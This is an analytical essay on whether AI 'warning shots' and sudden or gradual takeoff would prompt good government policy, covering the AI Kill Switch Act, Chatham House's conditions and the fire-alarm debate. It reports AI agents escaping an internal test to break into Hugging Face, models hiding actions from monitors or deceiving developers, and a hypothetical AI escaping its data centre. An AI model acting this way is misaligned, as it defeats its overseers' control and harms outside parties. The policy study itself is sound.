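Elmore's best example of a warning shot that worked is ChatGPT's effect on her. She already had firm views about what it would mean for a computer to talk like a person, and when she saw one do it, she quit her job and set up PauseAI US within months. Many others got the same surprise and decided to invest in AI. This supports her claim that prior beliefs determine what people learn from a shock. It also means campaigners are competing with others to shape those beliefs.

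### What would make a shock more useful?

One commenter on Elmore's post suggested hoping for "windows of opportunity" instead of disasters. The commenter argued that people who expect such windows should meanwhile keep proposals in reserve, build relationships with officials, and avoid claims that might sound reasonable in a crisis but would damage their credibility now. Elmore agreed with all of this but added that nobody can exploit a sudden event without earlier groundwork.

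They still seem to differ on how much to say now. If a campaigner keeps quiet about loss of control to protect her reputation, the public may not know what it means when it happens, but if she talks about it constantly, she may by then have lost the trust of the officials she needs. Elmore's hospital story illustrates the first danger, and Leicht's account of the campaigns after ChatGPT is a reason to take the second seriously.

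Others argue that the political response depends on whether voters and officials feel the harm themselves. They say the attack on Hugging Face had a limited effect because most people saw it as one AI company's problem with another, and that the public would have demanded a much stronger response if the agents had closed an airport. The strong local opposition to data centres fits this argument, because people can see the centres and associate them with higher electricity bills.

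Governments can act without much felt harm, though. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, they agreed to cut production of ozone-destroying chemicals before most people had noticed any damage, partly because manufacturers expected affordable substitutes. When people do feel a harm, they mostly want relief from that harm. Opposition to data centres, for example, has led to limits on data centres rather than rules on how AI companies test their models. Felt harm may therefore be a better guide to whether a government will act than to whether its action will address the most serious danger.

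### How the response can miss the danger

A proposal may succeed after a disaster mainly because it was ready. Around 1960 the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. US law already required companies to show that new drugs were safe, and a federal reviewer had kept thalidomide off the American market. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959 and had a stalled bill. Congress passed a version of it in 1962, and its most important new rule required companies to prove that their drugs worked. The rule may have been a good one, but the disaster was about safety, and nobody had doubted that thalidomide worked as a sedative.

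Yudkowsky and Soares give the more extreme example of the Iraq war. Some US officials already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government, and they used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. Yudkowsky and Soares think politicians could use a minor AI disaster in the same way to ban superintelligence, if enough people in government were prepared to. A poor match between shock and policy is therefore not always bad for campaigners.

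Governments can also treat the visible cause and leave the underlying one alone. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any AI disaster people survive will probably come from a fairly weak system, so the lessons may not apply to a stronger one. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that the real danger was the wrong people having AI, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had jailbroken the model, the companies could say that it was too stupid to notice and that a smarter one would be safer. Each response would address part of what went wrong but speed up the development that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

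If people blame a rival country for a shock, the policy response may target that country. The three chip bills that Congress was preparing to pass in December 2026 would limit China's access to advanced AI chips, but they would not help keep an American company's agents inside a test.

Finally, a shock can mobilise opponents. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that in September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, President Trump described the claim that AI would destroy the world as a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said legislation couldn't be rushed. Opposition can also outlast the crisis. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that gain-of-function research became harder to restrict after COVID-19 because the issue had become more political.

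### Chatham House's four conditions

The British foreign-policy institute Chatham House published a report in March 2026 on how governments could use an AI crisis to agree on lasting rules. It argues that four things determine how far a crisis leads to effective governance:

- **Framing:** people see the event as a shared threat, not an isolated failure.
- **Recognised authority:** somebody can take decisions quickly, and others accept their right to do so.
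- **Existing pathways:** laws, forums or emergency procedures already exist to put decisions into effect.
- **Aligned incentives:** enough of the important parties gain from keeping the reform after the crisis has passed.

Chatham House based these on three cases. The first three columns below summarise its account, and the last is a rough judgement about the United States in 2026.

| | Financial crisis, 2007–08 | WannaCry cyberattack in Britain, 2017 | International response to COVID-19 | Attack on Hugging Face, 2026 |
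|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Shared: experts understood how the crisis spread between banks | Shared: a global attack on no particular target | Disputed origin and distrust of experts | Agreed facts, disputed meaning |
| Authority | Central banks and finance ministries | A new national cyber security centre | A World Health Organization with no power to enforce | Unsettled among several departments and the White House |
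| Pathways | Bank regulators, the G20 | Mostly informal contacts | Weak | Few: some state laws on safety plans and incident reports, but no federal law written for unsafe models |
| Incentives | Every major economy was losing | Random harm, including to hospitals | Countries competed for vaccines | Some companies wanted rules, but the president preferred voluntary ones |

The financial crisis produced the most durable rules. Under one of them, regulators score the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and banks above a threshold automatically face closer supervision and must hold more capital. This is close to the if-then rules that Winter and Bullock want for AI.

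WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in about a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its handling of cyber emergencies afterwards, but little new international governance followed, because no institution had responsibility for the problem. The attack had a known cause and a fairly simple fix, so it was easier to learn from than an AI failure that even the developer can't explain.

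Chatham House chose three very different crises whose outcomes it already knew, so its four conditions are plausible explanations that nobody has yet tested on other cases. The conditions also concern whether governance lasts, not whether it addresses the right danger, and Chatham House deliberately avoids saying what good AI governance would be. A government could therefore meet all four and still end up with a durable law against the wrong kind of AI failure.

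### Would the AI Kill Switch Act have covered the attack on Hugging Face?

The AI Kill Switch Act shows that a bill can match the mood after an incident better than it addresses the incident itself. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and cited the attack in their announcement. But Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft Lieu posted is dated 13 July. Hugging Face did not make the intrusion public until three days later. In the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, one supporter praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question".

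The draft text of the U.S. House's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able to cut off users and shut down their systems. They would have to report a "covered incident" to the homeland security secretary within 15 days of learning of it. After deciding that such an incident had occurred, the secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a shutdown. A company could appeal, but asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order, and disobeying it could cost $20 million a day.

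A covered incident is any of four things:

1. Somebody or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
3. The system hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

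Only the second of the four requires deaths or large losses, so the secretary could respond to many failures before they became disasters. But all four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of hacking ability, so TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* warned that the attack might not qualify for a shutdown order.

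The answer depends on how a court would read the exclusion. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment" and Hugging Face's servers were not part of one. OpenAI could reply that this requirement applies only to red-teaming. The bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it, so a badly contained test might still be excluded.

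A second difficulty is that OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. The bill covers companies that offer an expensive AI system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so an unreleased model would not by itself bring a company under the law. OpenAI's other products might do so, but it is unclear whether the secretary's powers would then extend to a model the company used only internally.

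The drafters had a good reason to exclude tests. Companies test whether a model will resist being shut down before they release it. If every finding of resistance led to a report and a possible government order, companies might run fewer tests. A narrower exclusion could avoid this by exempting only what stays inside the test, so that any system that reaches outside computers is still covered. The secretary couldn't make that change alone, because the draft lets the secretary update the definitions of the companies and systems covered, but not the definition of an incident.

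Even with better wording, a shutdown order would probably have come too late to prevent the break-in, since OpenAI did not publicly identify its models as the cause until five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in. An order might have prevented a second attack. The bill would be more useful against a released system that kept doing damage while its developer hesitated, which is a real danger but a different one from agents escaping a company's own tests.

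As of 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, which quoted the same exclusion for testing. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. House Democrats had elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November, so the bill will have a well-placed sponsor if he has to reintroduce it.

Legislators who wrote bills after the attack could tailor them more closely to what had happened. In September, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to WLRN, the bill asks the US standards agency to develop ways to find, track and control AI agents. It is closer to what went wrong at OpenAI, but it would produce guidelines, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act would give the government power to stop a system.

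### Does preparation work?

Most people in this debate, including the sceptics, recommend preparing for the next policy window. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that almost nobody is doing so, especially for ambiguous events. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, calls the value of preparation a hypothesis and offers three supporting cases, including the Patriot Act, which drew on surveillance proposals that predated the attacks of 11 September 2001.

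Another example is the bank rescue of 2008. Treasury officials had written a memo that April about buying troubled mortgage assets. The shorter, three-page proposal that Congress built on dates from September, not months earlier as gabsherm says. Congress passed a much expanded version within two weeks. The early plan helped the government act quickly, and when the Treasury then decided that buying shares in banks would work better, the law's broad wording allowed the change.

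The third case began in March 2020, when the Cyberspace Solarium Commission published more than 80 recommendations on cyber security. That December, the public learned that hackers had broken into US agencies through SolarWinds software. According to gabsherm, the government carried out about 80% of the commission's recommendations within five years. But despite this preparation, Congress didn't pass a law on reporting cyber incidents until March 2022, 15 months after the SolarWinds disclosure. In the meantime, a ransomware attack also shut down a major fuel pipeline. The agency in charge then missed an October 2025 deadline for the law's detailed rules.

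As gabsherm notes, the successful proposals in all three cases came through relationships inside government. Legislators on the cyber commission, for example, could take its ideas to colleagues who already trusted them. Outside groups may need years to get to know the staff who draft bills, and they will compete with the more than 3,500 people registered to lobby the US government on AI. Advisory bodies could also help, but several have closed or shrunk, including a board that was investigating a cyberattack when the government dissolved it.

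The House caucus on AI safety that formed in November 2026 could take over part of this role. Its members could explain an incident to colleagues within days, before rival explanations become accepted, and they might seem more credible because they come from both parties. But a caucus can't send a bill to the House floor or compel a company to hand over its logs. This one has not yet faced an incident, so there is no evidence of how well it would work.

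The three cases show that a prepared proposal can shape the law after a crisis. They don't show how often this happens, because all three succeeded. Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes is better evidence, though the two differed in more than how well organised the experts were. One proposal that failed was about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness in President Biden's main spending plan, which Congress removed while COVID-19 was still killing people. A commenter on Soares's post thought the proposal's supporters had enough influence to get it onto the agenda, but not enough to protect it from competing interests.

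The AI bills of 2026 also show that legislators who have a proposal ready before a shock still depend on others to schedule it and vote for it. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft on AI, which they later split into separate bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the House science committee approved its share of the bills in July, but none of those had reached the House floor by mid-September. The safety rules for the most powerful systems went to another committee as the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in November.

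A better test of preparation would list the proposals that were ready before several shocks, including those since forgotten, and compare how many became law with how many of those written afterwards did. It would also record whether each law covered the kind of event that drew attention to it. Drafters of AI bills can make a simpler check now by asking whether their bill would have applied to each known incident and near miss. That check would have revealed the problem with the AI Kill Switch Act's testing exclusion as soon as OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

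## Would a sudden takeoff draw more useful action than a gradual one?

Most writers who compare sudden and gradual takeoffs expect governments to do better in a gradual one, partly because it gives people more time to prepare proposals and find allies for them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a slow takeoff would leave time to get governments on board, whereas a fast one would come without much warning.

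*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs OpenAI's reasons for preferring a slow takeoff. It argues that the most useful period for regulators is after companies have deployed very powerful systems but before anyone has AGI, because governments often regulate in response to something and then need time to draft, approve and implement their measures. This responds to premise 3, the claim that the extra time of a gradual takeoff goes largely unused. It shows that the extra time comes when governments could use it well, but not that they will use it.

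Few writers argue outright that a gradual takeoff would draw less government action than a sudden one. Some doubt that any event will convince everyone, and others expect the public to get used to AI. The political objection mostly combines these separate claims.

### Is there a fire alarm for AI?

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which students filled out a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. When all three people were real participants, five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough.

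Yudkowsky thinks nobody wanted to look panicky, so they all tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting. A fire alarm solves this by creating common knowledge. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

He argued that no development in AI will do the same, for two main reasons. The first is that the signs will always be open to dispute. When a computer does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people can conclude that the task was easier than they had thought, as they did when Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. The second is that outsiders can't see what the people on the leading project know. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Three years later he oversaw the first one, and most of the world learned about atomic weapons from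 headlines about Hiroshima.

Disputed signs are mainly a problem for a gradual takeoff, in which people can explain away one sign after another for years, while hidden progress is mainly a problem for a sudden one. If Yudkowsky is right about both, neither path will produce a moment when everybody agrees it is time to act, so his essay doesn't support premise 4, the claim that a sudden takeoff would shock governments into acting.

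The essay was mostly about when researchers should start working on alignment, but the events of 2026 give some idea of how well it applies to politicians. Legislators from both parties called for new rules after Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone, so embarrassment no longer seems to be the main obstacle in Congress. But President Trump called such warnings a hoax the same month. Saying that AI is dangerous has become respectable, but it has not become common knowledge that governments need to act.

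### Grace's reply: concern can grow without an alarm

Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, doubted that even real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, and people surrounded by calm actors still stayed where they were. She thinks people usually respond to danger as evidence and discussion slowly build up. A few people help by speaking up early and risking embarrassment, just as each person who leaves the room makes it easier for the next to follow.

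Grace's examples include climate change, genetic engineering and damage to the ozone layer. A small group of people were already worried about the ozone layer and investigating it when the US National Academy of Sciences backed their hypothesis in 1976. Several countries then banned the chemicals responsible. She could find no single event that had convinced everyone.

Grace accepted that fear of embarrassment may make society slower and more cautious about raising the alarm than it should be, and that the usual process doesn't look obviously good enough for AI. A commenter on her essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, argued that most dangers have no alarm because ways of creating common knowledge are hard to set up, and that this is bad news. Grace's examples can't show whether this is right, because she was looking for cases in which people had become concerned.

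If concern spreads through conversation, a gradual takeoff has a clear advantage over a sudden one. Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol 13 years after scientists proposed, in 1974, that chlorofluorocarbons were destroying ozone. A takeoff that lasted weeks would leave little time for a similar conversation.

Grace also pointed out that somebody has to build a fire alarm. She suggested writing cautious policies long before an emergency, because people don't look frightened when they write a rule for a distant situation. This also supports the if-then rules that Winter and Bullock propose. Such a rule could help in either a sudden or a gradual takeoff, if it was in force before the takeoff began.

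### Barnett's case for regulation by default

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, was more optimistic than Grace. In 2023 he criticised "the assumption of an inattentive humanity" in many stories about AI risk. In one of these, published by Marius Hobbhahn in 2022, an AI model tries to escape from its data centre and people forget the news as quickly as they forget an oil spill. Stefan Schubert had objected that people understand oil spills and don't expect them to multiply. He thought harm from a new technology that grew more powerful every year would alarm them much more. His argument is close to Slovic's idea of signal potential, and the reaction to the attack on Hugging Face supports it as far as attention is concerned.

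Barnett expected governments to regulate AI without a special push from people worried about AI risk. He thought capabilities would improve continuously and noticeably over years, giving researchers time to demonstrate failures and officials time to learn from them. He also argued that people plan ahead, often listen to experts, and want to avoid being killed. He gave a 60% to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a simulation, or to question it after altering its internal workings.

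Barnett's main evidence was President Biden's executive order, which President Trump later revoked. Most of the rest, such as hearings, open letters and a summit in Britain, showed attention to AI rather than adoption of policy. But some later events support him. California's SB 53 makes companies report certain cases in which a model deceives its developer, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government respond when a system hides its actions from a monitor. So legislators have noticed deception, which some of his opponents expected them to overlook. His forecast has eight years left, but rules adopted in 2034 would be too late if the point of no return came in 2030.

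Barnett worried more about bad rules than about a lack of rules. In 1998, for example, Congress passed a copyright law that banned breaking digital locks, even when the copying itself was legal, and critics say it discouraged research on cryptography. If Barnett is right, governments in a gradual takeoff are more likely to adopt policies that don't fit the danger than to adopt none.

### Getting used to AI and depending on it

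Others expect instead that the gradual spread of AI will make warnings look alarmist, because every year without a catastrophe seems to show that the worriers were wrong. Each such year is some evidence that systems of that strength are safe, but it is a mistake to assume that much stronger ones will be safe as well.

A sudden danger sometimes has a definite starting point, which gives people a reason to stop and assess the risk first. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. CERN, the European physics laboratory, had scientists review the risk of a catastrophe before it switched on its largest particle collider in 2008. In a gradual takeoff, a developer can justify each new model by saying it is only slightly more capable than the last, so there may never be an obvious time for such a review.

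This is probably the best argument that people would take less care in a gradual takeoff. But the precedents provide little evidence about governments. Scientists did the checking in both cases, and both projects went ahead. A sudden AI takeoff might also begin unscheduled, and then there would be no obvious day for a check either.

Dependence on AI may be a bigger obstacle than habituation. By the time AI systems cause serious loss of life, they may also be so useful that voters accept the deaths as they accept road deaths. Some people expect instead that a single incident in which a misaligned AI killed dozens would frighten the public enough to prompt action. The history of nuclear power suggests that either could happen. Italians voted against nuclear power the year after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023. France, which got most of its electricity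 from nuclear power, kept its reactors running.

If society grows more dependent on AI during a gradual takeoff, an early incident might be more likely to produce a law than a worse one later. *Warning shots* criticizes policymakers for not planning for the systems that the heads of AI companies predict within two years. If society postpones planning until AI is more capable, AI might also be harder to restrict by then.

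### When a sudden shock comes too late

The main reply to premise 4 is that a shock is useful only if people can still respond to it. The If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website says that superintelligences "don't give warning shots", and that once a hostile one exists, humanity has essentially already lost. Yudkowsky has said he expects economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone within seconds. In that scenario, the largest possible shock would produce no policy because it would kill everyone who could respond.

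In less extreme cases, the public might not hear about the takeoff until it was over. The public learned of Gemini's break-ins four months late, and many sudden takeoffs would finish within that time.

Premise 4 is more plausible if the takeoff lasts several months and becomes public near the start. Congress passed its first COVID-19 law within weeks, and in June 2026 a single government order made Anthropic withdraw two models. A sudden takeoff might also be simpler to stop if it involved only one company, since an order stopping that company might be decisive. According to Astral Codex Ten, a slow takeoff would offer many chances to influence events but "no real locus of control", because the outcome would depend on competition among many companies and governments. Stopping one company might then achieve little, because its rivals would carry on.

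The government would still have to give the right order. Officials who first grasped the power of AI during an emergency might decide they had to get it before China did, and order the company to go faster. A government that understands the military value of AI but not the danger of losing control of it could easily do more harm than one that takes no interest in AI.

The COVID-19 pandemic tested both slow and fast responses. Governments had 17 years to learn from the SARS outbreak of 2003, and then a few weeks to act on the first reports from China. Many used neither period well, and lost most of February 2020, when they could have been buying protective equipment and expanding testing. South Korea did better, partly because it had prepared after an outbreak of a related disease, MERS, killed 38 people there in 2015. The government had created a procedure for approving tests in an emergency,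 and used it to approve a COVID-19 test on 4 February 2020. A country facing a sudden AI takeoff might have had no reason to prepare beforehand.

### A comparison with invented numbers

A simple model can show how these considerations trade off. Suppose that governments act only after a salient event. The chance of adequate policy is then the product of three probabilities:

adequate policy = salient event in time × adoption in time × policy fits the danger

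"In time" means before the point of no return. Each probability assumes that the previous step has happened. The numbers in the table are invented and give the sudden path a large advantage in adoption.

| | Gradual takeoff | Sudden takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a salient event in time | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Chance of adoption in time | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance that the policy fits the danger | 0.5 | 0.3 |
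| Chance of adequate policy | 0.14 | 0.072 |

With these numbers, governments are twice as likely to respond in time to a sudden shock as to gradual progress, but the gradual path is about twice as likely to produce adequate policy. Even if governments were certain to adopt a policy after a sudden shock, the probability of adequate policy would be only 0.09. Anyone who prefers a sudden takeoff for its political effects therefore has to argue that the shock would probably come early enough, or that a rushed policy would probably be good.

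The order reverses if the chance of adoption on the gradual path falls below about 0.21, which could happen through habituation. Suppose a gradual takeoff with any salient events has five of them, and each has a 10% chance of leading to a law. The chance of at least one law is then about 41%, close to the figure in the table. But if people get used to AI incidents and the 10% chance halves with each event, the chance of at least one law is only about 18%. The gradual path then scores 0.064, slightly less than the sudden one.

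The model leaves out laws that need no salient event, such as the US bird flu laws, so it probably understates how much useful action a gradual takeoff would draw. It also leaves out what developers do to make their systems safer. If AI progress is fast enough, even a gradual takeoff can move faster than legislators can act, as in the earlier model of legislating against a growing danger. Laws would then be less likely to pass in time, and less likely to fit the danger well, than assumed in the table.

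### Smooth progress with sudden failures

The table leaves out a mixed case, in which capabilities grow smoothly but AI systems fail suddenly and in public. This is roughly what happened in 2026.

Smooth progress can produce abrupt failures because many harmful acts require several steps to go right. Suppose an AI agent has to complete ten steps in a row to break into a network, and its reliability at each step rises by five percentage points a year, from 80% to 95%. Its chance of completing the attack rises from 11% to 20%, then 35%, then 60%. Unlike the rise in reliability, the first successful attack also has a specific date and victim.

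Politically, the mixed case could combine the advantages of both paths, since governments would get shocks and have time to respond to them. If visible failures raised the chance of a salient event in time from 0.7 to 0.9, and nothing else changed, the gradual path's score would rise from 0.14 to 0.18. But the other terms could change too. More failures could mean more habituation, and governments might write rules for the failures they saw, such as break-ins, while missing ones that are harder to see, such as a model that behaves well only during tests. Sceptics of warning shots expect this kind of mistake.

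A takeoff could also be gradual for years and then become sudden, for instance if AI systems took over all AI research and began to improve themselves much faster. Laws already in force would still apply in the sudden phase, but there might be no time to pass new ones. Anyone who expects this kind of takeoff has the strongest reason to push for rules, emergency powers and if-then triggers during the gradual phase, even if no event so far seems to justify them.

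Regulation could make the later stages of AI progress more sudden. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* warns that a moratorium on large training runs would create a "compute overhang", meaning computing power that developers could use but haven't yet. When the moratorium ended, they could immediately train much larger models, and capabilities might jump. Legislators could reduce this risk by limiting the supply of chips during the moratorium, or by raising the permitted size of training runs in small steps afterwards.
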